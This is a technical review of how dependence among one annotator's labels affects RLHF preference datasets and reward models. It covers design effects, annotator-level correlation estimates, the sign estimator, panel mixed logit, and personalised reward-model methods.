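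*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the average number of examples per annotator in two public datasets. In MultiPref, 189 annotators recruited through the survey platform Prolific judged about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four people per pair, or about 225 examples per annotator. In HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 workers hired through the vendor Scale AI covered about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored both responses in each pair, and the average worker handled 75 examples. An "example" here is probably one scored response, because even five people per pair would give only 60 pairs per worker. If so, the average worker made about 37 comparisons.

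OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT data were far more concentrated, with about 40 contractors and about 5,000 comparisons per contractor. The table shows how many independent comparisons each of the three datasets would be equivalent to if ρ were 0.1 in all of them and every annotator within a dataset labelled the same number of comparisons.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons each | Total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
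|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 501 | 400 |
| MultiPref | 189 | 225 | 42,500 | 23 | 1,800 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1,000 | 37 | 37,000 | 4.6 | 8,000 |

The largest dataset has the smallest effective sample size, and the smallest dataset has the largest.

Averages also don't show how much the busiest annotators contributed. If a tenth of MultiPref's annotators had supplied half of its labels, differences in taste between annotators would add as much variance as if only 68 people had each labelled an equal share.

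Outsiders can't always check for dependence among one annotator's labels. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 at first included only one combined judgement per pair, and Zhang and colleagues later published the individual annotations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that annotator identities are not reliably available in preference datasets. Combining labels by majority vote leaves the rows dependent, since the same person still influences many of them, and removes the information an analyst would need to cluster by annotator.

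Zhang and colleagues also studied why annotators disagree. Annotators gave conflicting preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of these disagreements that the researchers coded by hand, response length played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. These tastes may resemble the persistent ones in panel mixed logit, but coding one pair at a time can't show whether they persist. Someone who picked the shorter answer on one prompt might pick the longer one on the next, so a researcher would have to follow the same people across pairs to find out.

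### A rough estimate from pairwise labels

The short-story study, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, did this on a small scale, with seven students. Its 60 story pairs covered three match-ups, 20 pairs each, between a reasoning model and an older or simpler one. For each match-up, the researchers fitted

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{student } a \text{ prefers the reasoning model in pair } i) = \beta_0 + u_i + v_a,$$

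where $u_i$ is a random effect for the pair and $v_a$ one for the student. The variance of $v_a$ measures how much the students differ in their liking for the reasoning model.

For overall preference, the estimated variance was 0.22 when the students compared two DeepSeek models. When they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, it was 0.49 at one GPT-5 reasoning-effort setting and 0.58 at the other. These variances correspond to correlations (ρ) of about 0.04, 0.10 and 0.11 between two labels that one student gave on different pairs. The students also answered five narrower questions about each pair, such as which story was more authentic or more engaging. Across those questions, the variance ranged from 0.04 to 1.02, and ρ from roughly 0.01 to 0.16.

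These estimates are very imprecise. Even if the researchers had observed each student's taste without error, with only seven students the population variance could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate. For the first GPT-5 match-up, ρ could then be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.3.

Although these correlations look small, accounting for them changed the conclusions. When the researchers resampled story pairs and ignored who had judged them, the intervals excluded an even split for 10 of the study's 18 combinations of match-up and question. That fell to 5 when they resampled students, and the random-effects model also gave 5. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of resamples when the researchers resampled only pairs, but that near-certainty disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between students.

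The estimates apply only to annotators' preference for one model's stories over another's. Preferences for other features, such as length or accuracy, would each have their own value of ρ.

A larger study's design would allow a better estimate. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) asked 455 listeners to judge up to 30 pairs of synthetic voices each. Half of the listeners chose the voice that sounded more human, and half chose the one they would rather talk to. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with one random effect for each listener's habit of favouring the first or second voice and another for each listener's view of each speech system. Only the second effect reflects listeners' tastes in the systems, and its variance would give ρ directly. However, the published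 results concern the voices rather than the listeners. On both questions, voices within a system varied about three quarters as much as the systems did.

Indirect evidence also suggests that dependence matters in other kinds of annotation. A 2023 analysis of the POPQUORN annotation data included a random effect for items but none for annotators. When *Who and What?* (2026) repeated the analysis with an annotator effect added, every significant result lost its significance. Leaving out the annotator effect is especially risky in studies of annotator traits, because a trait such as age has only one value per person, so extra labels from the same person add no new values.

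### What cancels when ratings become comparisons

Most measurements of annotator variation come from ratings, in which a person scores each response. Much of the variation in ratings can't affect a comparison between two responses. If an annotator scores everything generously, both responses gain equally and the preferred one stays the same.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, collected data that make it possible to separate the two kinds of variation. Eight language models summarised the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers then rated every model's output on 290 sentences, from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings with none missing. Write annotator i's rating of model s on sentence p as

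$$y_{isp} = \text{(terms shared by all annotators)} + a_i + b_{ip} + c_{is} + e_{isp}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the annotator's general leniency, $b_{ip}$ their reaction to the sentence whichever model wrote the emojis, $c_{is}$ their liking for the model, and $e_{isp}$ whatever is left. If the same person compares models A and B on the same sentence, the annotator's part of the difference is

$$(c_{iA} - c_{iB}) + (e_{iAp} - e_{iBp}).$$

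Because both $a_i$ and $b_{ip}$ cancel, the study's figures of 29.1% of the variance for annotator identity and 22.9% for the interaction between annotator and sentence give no information about the dependence of pairwise labels. The other shares in the table are either reported in the study or derived from its analysis of variance.

| Source of variation | Share | In a comparison of two models on one sentence |
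|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 29.1% | Cancels |
| Annotator and sentence | 22.9% | Cancels |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Cancels |
| Annotator and model | about 3.4% | Remains, and links all of an annotator's labels |
| Model and sentence | about 4.7% | Remains |
| Residual | 32.6% | Remains |

For the differences in rating, ρ is the annotator-and-model share divided by the sum of all the shares that remain, 3.4/(3.4 + 4.7 + 32.6), or about 0.08. Recording only which model scored higher would lower ρ to perhaps 0.05. This is close to the short-story estimates, although the task was quite different and there were only three annotators.

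A correlation of this size has a large effect over 290 sentences. The usual test, which treats sentences as independent units, finds significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. Sadab and Sakhawat repeated it with annotators as the independent units and found none. In their analysis of variance, the interaction between model and annotator was about 32 times as large as the residual that the usual test uses. Dropping either of two annotators changed the top-ranked model, and Claude 3 Haiku moved between first and last place.

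The study also calculated how many annotators a reliable ranking would need. Its reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between models, was 0.336. With 290 sentences, reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would take 27 annotators. Even an unlimited number of sentences would raise the coefficient only to about 0.35 with three annotators, according to the study's figures. The estimate of 27 may be too low, because the annotators disagreed about the models more than the models differed, which leaves little evidence of any real difference between them.

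Part of the disagreement arose because the annotators valued extra emojis differently. One gave 0.33 extra points for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09, and for the third the effect was slightly negative and not significant. Panel mixed logit would describe this difference as a random coefficient on the number of emojis. The panel's average preference for extra emojis favoured the models that wrote the most. The number of emojis explained 79% of the variance between models, and the ranking changed almost completely when the researchers compared only outputs of equal length.

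The same cancellation applies to other studies that use ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026), for instance, has 16 ratings from each participant, one for each of four models in four subject areas, and fits a random effect for each participant's average rating. That effect matters for the precision of an average score, but it cancels in the difference between one participant's ratings of two models.

### Shared shifts and correlated errors

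*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 audit framework, states that the intraclass correlation among annotators in this kind of work "has not been directly measured". This refers to the correlation between labels from different people who share a vendor, a region or working conditions, with one label from each person. The short-story study doesn't provide that measurement, because it measured the correlation between labels from the same person.

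Under the framework, an annotator's state of mind may affect the labels. People who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a comforting response by δ, the overall share of labels favoring comforting responses rises by fδ. In one of the framework's illustrations, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, so the share rises by 3 percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%.

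Neither hiring more annotators under the same conditions nor making the labels independent reduces the 3-point shift. A shared shift changes what the reward model estimates, whereas correlation between annotators only makes the estimate less precise. However, correlation also makes the shift harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of the share is 1.6 points, so a 3-point shift would be nearly two standard errors and an auditor might notice it. If correlation cuts the effective sample size to 48, as in the framework's example, the standard error is 7.2 points and an auditor could not distinguish the shift from sampling error.

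A shift of 3 points corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12, but training can magnify it. The ideal solution to the usual reinforcement-learning objective multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

No one has yet shown that this happens in preference data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the numbers above are illustrations. The framework proposes testing whether one annotator's labels drift during a session, and whether many annotators' labels move together when a vendor changes its rules or sends them more disturbing material. Both should happen if state of mind matters. Such drift would also make two labels from the same afternoon more alike than two given a month apart,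 so a single ρ would only be an average. In the short-story study, the time students took per pair stayed fairly steady, and four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought that tiredness would have changed their answers, and two said "maybe".

### When annotators disagree with themselves

Noise lowers ρ, because if an annotator often gives different answers to the same question, one of their labels is less help in predicting the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotation responses reflect no settled preference. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a scale from 0 to 100.

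PRISM counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found 136 such pairs among 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%). A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent (55%). This check appears to match pairs on the prompt alone, so it probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which a careful person could score differently. The 55% rate also hardly changes as the threshold rises from loosely similar prompts to identical ones. The 20% figure is therefore more relevant to repeatability.

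One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases with identical prompts and responses and judged that in 25 the content gave no basis for a stable preference. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often annotators repeat their scores.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model would be. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

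These figures measure the noise in a person's scores. Calculating ρ for pairwise labels also requires knowing how much people differ in their preference for one response over another, so none of the figures can be converted into ρ. If a person's whole scale shifts, their scores can also move by 20 points from one day to the next without changing which of two responses they prefer.

In the study, annotators whose harm scores were more consistent also gave higher scores, by about 13 points on average, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out inconsistent annotators to reduce noise may therefore also shift the data towards a stricter view of harm. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

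To the objection that annotator-specific parameters could account for all this, Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model doesn't distinguish responses with no preference behind them from responses that depend on wording, and that the two need different treatment. This is a fair criticism of using annotator effects to find out what people value. It applies less to error bars, because a cluster-robust standard error doesn't depend on why one person's labels are alike.

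They propose repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items in a different session, with at least 20 other items in between, which would help fill the gap in measurement. A developer who did this with pairwise comparisons and kept the annotator identities could run the test for persistent disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues describe, at an added cost of 5% to 10%.

### Repeated answers from an AI judge

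Repeated judgements are much cheaper to collect from a language model than from a person. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to decide whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, with sampling random enough for its answers to vary. This gave 52,500 judgements in total.

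On the easier of two sets of items, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model under the standard prompt, doubling the number of verdicts to twenty would raise the equivalent number only from 1.81 to 1.89. Larger models did not clearly have lower correlations. Under the standard prompt, the smallest model had the highest correlation, and a model with 26 billion parameters had the second highest.

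Ignoring the correlation made the results badly overconfident. A standard statistical model that assumes independent verdicts produced 95% intervals for the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and item set, none of the intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels. With one extra parameter for the correlation, the model's intervals contained that rate in about 90% of cases on the easier item set and 57% on the harder one. Most of the remaining failures came from judges that were no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

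These correlations are much higher than the 0.1 or so from the short stories, but they describe repeated verdicts on the same item, whereas ρ describes one annotator's labels on different items. Part of the correlation comes from the items themselves, since a judge that misreads a difficult answer once will probably misread it again. The verdicts also rated single answers as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers. With pairwise labels too, asking a judge about the same pair ten times should add little information, while asking about ten different pairs should add a good deal more, at least about that judge.

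More labels from the same judge don't show how other judges would have answered. A dataset labelled by one AI model is a single cluster (J = 1), so the taste part of the variance, τ²/J, stays at τ² however many labels the model supplies. We also can't estimate τ² from such a dataset, because estimating the variance between annotators requires at least two of them.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores across a set of multilingual tasks, compared with 1.2% for the phrasing of the instructions. Some of the 8.7% is presumably differences in leniency, which would cancel when one judge compares two responses.

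Using several judges helps only if they differ enough. The short-story study used five AI judges, all of which favoured the reasoning models on every question. Three of the five were the same Llama model with different prompts, and the study cautions that they are not independent replications. Clustering by judge would give five clusters, although the judges came from only three separately trained models.

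## Simulations with known annotator tastes

Nobody knows an annotator's true tastes, so a researcher with human data can only check how well a model predicts further labels. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the tastes, generates labels from them and measures how far each method's estimate is from the chosen tastes. If the estimate stays wrong however many people and labels the researcher adds, the method is biased. But the result holds only for the kind of tastes the researcher chose, and a method may do well just because the simulated people match its assumptions.

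### Why decided annotators count for less

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover average utility from anonymous labels. They first work out what the pooled loss estimates when annotators differ. Suppose the reward is linear in a list of features, annotator i has tastes $\beta_i$, and the feature differences d between responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of tastes:

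$$\hat\beta_{\text{pooled}} \propto \mathbb{E}_i\big[w(\beta_i)\,\beta_i\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma'(\beta\cdot d)\big].$$

The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), the variance of the annotator's choice. It is 0.25 for someone equally likely to pick either response and close to zero for someone who is nearly certain, so annotators who are more certain get less weight. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, an annotator with a taste of 1 has a weight of 0.207, and one with a taste of 3 has a weight of 0.115. The second annotator's taste is three times as strong but has only 1.7 times the effect on the estimate.

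As a taste grows stronger, its weight in the pooled loss falls roughly in inverse proportion, so the product of taste and weight levels off, at about 0.40 in this example. The strongest possible preference therefore has nearly twice the influence of a taste of 1. Aouad and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that in the limit the pooled loss ignores the people who care most.

Unequal weights can change the direction of the estimate as well as its size. In one of the paper's examples (the feature names are added here), half of the annotators have a taste of 2 for accuracy and −1 for bluntness, and the other half have 0 for accuracy and 1 for bluntness. The average taste is therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for bluntness. The first group has stronger tastes, so its weight is 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the second. As a result, the pooled fit's coefficient for bluntness is 23% of its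 coefficient for accuracy, and its direction is 13 degrees from the true average.

### Counting wrong predictions instead

No method can recover average utility from anonymous labels in every population, so Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric about their mean. This means that for every annotator who likes something more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The normal distributions in most panel mixed logit models have this property. Under symmetry, the response with the higher average utility always wins more than half of its comparisons.

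The sign estimator therefore looks for scores that predict as many labels as possible. It replaces the pooled loss with

$$L_{\text{sign}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\big(r_\theta(x_k,y_k^+) - r_\theta(x_k,y_k^-)\big).$$

The sign estimator's loss for a wrong prediction is the same whether the score gap is 0.1 or 10, whereas the pooled loss would be 0.74 for the first mistake and 10 for the second. In the example with accuracy and bluntness, a majority prefers the more accurate response however blunt it is, so the sign estimator correctly gives bluntness no weight.

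The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so a training algorithm has no slope to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace it with the smooth curve 2σ(λt) − 1 and raise λ from 1 to 15 during training, so the curve gets steadily closer to a step. The change takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require annotator identities.

Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry for each response separately, but their proof requires the difference between two responses to be symmetric, which is a stronger condition. Suppose three equal groups depart from the average by 1, 0 and −1 on response A, and by −1, 1 and 0 on response B. The departures on each response are symmetric, but the differences (A minus B) are 2, −1 and −1, which are not. If the average utilities were equal, A would win only 47.3% of comparisons.

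Symmetry also rules out the lopsided populations where the pooled loss looks worst. With only two options, the sign estimator picks the one that wins more comparisons, so it also gets the earlier 70/30 population wrong.

Even when symmetry holds, the method recovers the direction of average tastes but not their size. This may not matter to a developer who tunes the penalty for drifting from the original language model, because rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing that penalty. But the scores no longer give choice probabilities. The usual sandwich formula for standard errors also doesn't work with a step function.

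Convergence is also slower. Aouad and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$, compared with the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of four. The proof assumes that every label comes from a different person, so it doesn't establish how precise the estimate would be when 20 people supply all the labels.

### The experiment with 200 personas

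Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 personas based on survey answers from real Americans. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers to about 500 questions and asked which of two chatbot replies that person would find more helpful. The replies came from 43,834 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each pair, they recorded the model's probability for each reply instead of a single choice.

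From these probabilities they fitted a taste vector with 2,880 features for each persona. They treated the 200 vectors as the true population and their mean as the target. To make a training set, they drew 4,000 users from the 200 personas, with replacement, and generated five labels per user. That makes 20,000 labels, although the paper's main results are for 200,000.

| | Pooled loss | Sign estimator |
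|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |

The sign estimator did better even though the personas' tastes were not exactly symmetric. The practical gain is smaller than the angles suggest. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an error of 63 degrees would reverse the ranking of 35% of pairs. In fact 11.6% were reversed, so much of the error must be in features on which the responses hardly differ.

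It is less clear that differences between personas caused the 63-degree error. Two random personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. For differences of that size near an even split, the attenuation formula gives a shrinkage of about 2% or 3%. When Aouad and colleagues doubled the spread of tastes, the pooled error rose only from 63.2 to 65.9 degrees.

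The paper reports no run in which all annotators have the same tastes. The pooled loss would be correct in such a run, so any remaining error would have another cause, such as the difficulty of estimating 2,880 coefficients. The two methods also used different training settings, including a learning rate 100 times higher for the sign estimator. The experiment is good evidence that changing the loss helped here, but weaker evidence about why it helped.

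Another limitation is that one language model played all 200 personas, and it may have made them more alike than the people they represent.

### Sorting users into groups

Aouad and colleagues also compared the sign estimator with a method that uses annotator identities. It assumes that there are K types of user and works as follows:

1. Start with K taste vectors scattered around the pooled estimate.
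2. Assign each user to the vector that best predicts that user's labels.
3. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group, then average the K vectors.

With two groups, this beat the pooled loss. Results got worse with three and five groups, and the sign estimator beat every version. Aouad and colleagues suggest that smaller groups made the estimates noisier or that the algorithm got stuck in a poor solution.

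Five labels are too few for step 2 to work well unless the types are very different. Suppose two equally common types pick the cautious answer 55% and 45% of the time. Sorting users by the majority of their five labels puts 41% of them in the wrong group. It also exaggerates the disagreement, because the groups in step 3 then appear to pick the cautious answer 69% and 31% of the time. Each extra group also adds 2,880 coefficients, so five groups require estimating 14,400 coefficients from the design's 20,000 labels.

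Panel mixed logit avoids this sorting problem because it averages over possible tastes instead of choosing one type for each annotator. The experiment didn't include a continuous panel mixed logit, so the results don't show that the sign estimator would beat one. But such a model would have been hard to fit, because an unrestricted covariance matrix for 2,880 tastes has over four million distinct entries, and Hess and Train found that even ordinary mixed logit models need larger samples than researchers commonly assume.

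### Predicting the same annotators again

An older simulation favours annotator effects. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, extended HodgeRank, a method that ranks items by fitting scores to comparisons with least squares. Their model for annotator u's comparison of items i and j is

$$y_{uij} = \underbrace{\theta_i - \theta_j}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\delta_{ui} - \delta_{uj}}_{\text{personal}} + \gamma_u + \varepsilon_{uij}.$$

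Here θ is the common score, δ is the annotator's departure from it, γ is a habit of favouring one side of the screen, and ε is noise. Xu and colleagues call δ and γ random effects, but they don't draw them from a fitted population distribution as panel mixed logit does. They assume that most annotators don't depart from the common score. The algorithm starts from the pooled ranking and gradually gives annotators their own terms, beginning with those for whom the evidence of a difference is strongest. They choose the stopping point by cross-validation.

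The simulation had 500 annotators, who each made between 100 and 500 comparisons among 30 items. About 40% of the annotators had personal tastes, and a separate random 40% had a habit of favouring one side. Models were trained on 70% of the comparisons and tested on the rest. Adding annotator terms cut the average test error from 0.130 to 0.095.

This is close to the best possible result. The figures are consistent with squared error, to which the simulated noise alone contributes 0.09. Side habits (0.016) and personal tastes (0.024) account for the rest of the pooled method's 0.130. The annotator terms therefore removed nearly 90% of the avoidable error.

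However, the test comparisons came from the same annotators as the training data, so this simulation measures personalisation. The pooled scores are already unbiased estimates of the average, because the personal departures average to zero and the model is linear, with no logistic curve to cause attenuation. The annotator terms improved predictions for these 500 people without correcting any bias in the common ranking.

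Xu and colleagues also found lower test errors on three sets of human comparisons, but some of that gain came from careless clicking. In the image-quality data, nine of the first ten annotators to receive personal rankings had clicked the same side every time. The researchers traced this to the website, which selected the left button by default.

### Panel and cross-sectional estimation

Econometricians have similarly asked whether it helps to know which choices came from the same person when fitting a mixed logit model. It does if the model is correct. Hess and van Cranenburgh explain that the panel and cross-sectional likelihoods then lead to the same taste distribution in large samples, provided single choices contain enough information to identify it. The panel version is more precise because it also uses the dependence between one person's choices.

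Their travel data gave the opposite result, with the panel version predicting new people's choices less well. To test whether this could happen by chance, they took the fitted panel model as the truth and simulated 20 datasets from it, with the same people and trips. They then refitted both versions to each one.

In the simulated data, the panel version predicted new people about as well as the cross-sectional version and plain logit did. In the matching real data, the average probability it gave to the mode of travel people chose was 4.0 percentage points lower than the cross-sectional version's and 3.3 points lower than plain logit's. None of the 20 simulations produced a gap close to either of these, so the real travellers must have departed from the model, perhaps because of habit or because their tastes don't follow the assumed distributions. A developer could run the same check on a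 reward model with annotator effects before trusting its estimate of how much people differ.

In their 2019 simulation, Krueger and colleagues let tastes vary from choice to choice, with one third of the total variance within each person. A model that wrongly held each person's tastes fixed predicted new people's choices less accurately than one that allowed tastes to vary both between and within people. But it did just as well at predicting further choices by people already in the data.

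*On the treatment of the repeated observations in panel data* (Cherchi, 2011) used a real travel panel and synthetic data to study how much extra observations per person help. More observations made it easier to detect real effects, but identical observations made the model worse at reproducing the truth. For panel mixed logit, 500 varied comparisons should therefore be more useful than the same few comparisons repeated many times.

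### Why the simulations disagree

| Simulation | Choices or labels per person | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | 5 | Direction of average tastes | Sign estimator beats pooling and grouping |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 to 500 | Squared error for the same annotators | Annotator terms beat pooling |
| Hess and van Cranenburgh | 10 to 46 | Probability given to new people's choices | Panel, cross-sectional and plain logit about equal |

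Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the prediction target. An annotator's earlier labels are direct evidence about their next one, so annotator terms should help in the second simulation. They can help predict average tastes or those of new people only by improving the estimate of the population.

The number of labels per person determines how well a model can estimate the annotator terms. In the HodgeRank simulation, a typical annotator made 300 comparisons among 30 items and so saw each item about 20 times. In the persona experiment, each user gave five labels that depended on 2,880 features.

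The choice of scoring rule can change how methods rank, even when the target is the same. On the real travel data, Hess and van Cranenburgh also fitted a mixed logit with a more flexible taste distribution. For new people, it gave the chosen mode an average probability of 0.762, worse than plain logit's 0.778. But its average log-probability was slightly better, at −0.437 compared with −0.440. Average probability rewards confident correct guesses, while average log-probability heavily penalises giving the chosen mode a very low probability.

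None of these simulations resembles a commercial dataset with a few dozen annotators and thousands of labels each, where annotator identities could help more. In the earlier population, half the annotators have a utility difference of +2 in favour of the cautious answer and half have −1. This population is symmetric about its mean of +0.5, so the sign estimator's assumption holds. But a random sample of 20 annotators would include seven or fewer from the +2 group 13% of the time, and the pooled loss and the sign estimator would then both favour the blunt answer, even with unlimited labels from each annotator.

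A method that estimated each annotator's utility difference and averaged the results would make that mistake only if six or fewer did, which happens 6% of the time. A sample of 20 people usually isn't symmetric, even though the population is. Using annotator identities would halve the risk of choosing the wrong answer in this example, and hiring more annotators would reduce it for all three methods.

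## Reward models fitted with annotator effects on human data

A neural reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, its last-layer features, before it produces a score. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Panel mixed logit lets people differ in how much they care about price or running cost, and a neural version can let them differ in how much weight they give to the last-layer features.

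### A panel loss for a neural network

Suppose a small extra layer reduces the features to K numbers, $\phi_\theta(x,y)$, with K around 16. Annotator i's score is a shared score plus a personal part:

$$r_i(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) + w_i\cdot\phi_\theta(x,y), \qquad w_i \sim N(0, I).$$

The personal weights $w_i$ average zero across the population, so $r_\theta$ is the average utility. Fixing their variances at 1 is harmless because the network can scale up any feature on which people differ more. Without the extra layer, the model would need 8.4 million variances and covariances to describe how people differ.

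For annotator i's t-th label, let $\Delta r_{it}$ and $\Delta\phi_{it}$ be the shared score and features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The panel loss is

$$-\sum_i \log \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \sigma\big(\Delta r_{it} + w\cdot\Delta\phi_{it}\big)\Big] N(w;0,I)\,dw.$$

One way to compute the integral is to draw many weight vectors and average the results. This takes little computation, because the network runs only once per response and each draw then needs only a few multiplications. With 500 labels, 16 features and 1,000 draws, that makes 8 million multiplications, far fewer than the network needs to process a single word. Memory is a bigger problem, because the logarithm applies to the whole integral. The loss therefore doesn't split into separate terms for each label, and a training batch has to contain all of an annotator's labels. For an InstructGPT contractor,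 that could mean 10,000 responses. Random draws would also rarely land near the tastes of someone with so many labels.

A variational approximation avoids both problems. It gives each annotator a normal distribution $q_i$ over likely weights, and training adjusts its mean and variances to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log L_i \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_i}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r_{it}+w\cdot\Delta\phi_{it})\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).$$

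The first term is larger when the weights predict the annotator's labels well. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes departures from the population distribution, which produces shrinkage. The bound is a sum over labels, so a batch can include 50 of an annotator's 500 labels if it counts only a tenth of that annotator's penalty. Grouping batches by annotator is still convenient, because one draw of the weights can then be used for many labels. With 16 features, each annotator adds 32 numbers to the model.

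Fitting a single best weight vector for each annotator, with a penalty on large weights, avoids the integral but lets the network shrink the penalty by rescaling its features. Multiplying the features by 100 and dividing the weights by 100 changes no prediction and makes a squared penalty 10,000 times smaller. The developer would have to restrict the features or tune the amount of shrinkage on held-out data. The integral prevents this problem because it averages over weights of a fixed typical size.

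The panel loss also reduces the influence of annotators who label a lot. In a panel model with one taste, a standard deviation of 0.5 and the information per label used earlier, an annotator with 2,000 labels has only about 15% more weight in the average than one with 100, instead of twenty times as much. If the annotators who label most have unusual tastes, the two losses will converge to different scores.

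For a new person with no labels, the best guess for the personal weights is zero, which leaves the shared score. To predict that person's choices, the developer also has to average the choice probability over possible weights, which moves it towards 50%. Once the person has labelled a few pairs, the developer can freeze the network and estimate only their 16 weights. When training a single policy for everyone, the developer can use the shared score if the target is average utility. If the target is the share of people who prefer a response, the developer has to average predicted probabilities over the population instead.

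### One weight vector per rater

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built nearly this model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). Each rater's score is a weighted sum of features that the network learns from everyone's labels. They estimate one weight vector per rater, without assuming a population distribution for the weights or integrating over one, and they limit the number of features or impose other restrictions to prevent overfitting. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit the weights by logistic regression.

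Barreto and colleagues' main experiment used simulated raters on 60,829 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. With ten labels from each of 500 new raters, their model predicted about 70% of those raters' preferences correctly. They also trained an ordinary pooled model and refitted only its last layer for each new rater, but this did no better than the unchanged pooled model. The network therefore needed annotator identities during training, while it was learning which features to compute.

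A more realistic test used 8 or 10 public reward models as raters and held one out each time. The method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, each of those reward models represents an average over many people, and individuals might differ more than these averages do. The test also included only examples where at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, whereas a normal dataset would contain many more comparisons on which everybody agrees.

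Barreto and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the gap between the training loss and the true loss. The bound depends on the number of raters and labels in much the same way as the variance of a pooled coefficient, and for a fixed total number of labels it is lowest when each rater gives only one. They show that if everyone has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between raters can need more data than one that doesn't to reach the same accuracy.

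### Variational Preference Learning

A developer serving millions of users may not want to fit weights for each one. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, the encoder, to infer a person's tastes from a few labels. The encoder takes several comparisons by one annotator and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector z. The reward model takes a draw of z with the prompt and response. A new user answers a few survey questions, and the encoder estimates their z without further training.

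Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective for a user h with n labels as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_t(z)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).$$

The model uses one z for all of a person's labels, so it does account for dependence between them. With β = 1/n, the objective equals the panel bound divided by n. For eight labels β would be 0.125, but Kim and Kim tried values from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. With a penalty this small, the spread of z is a poor guide to how uncertain the model should be about a person's tastes.

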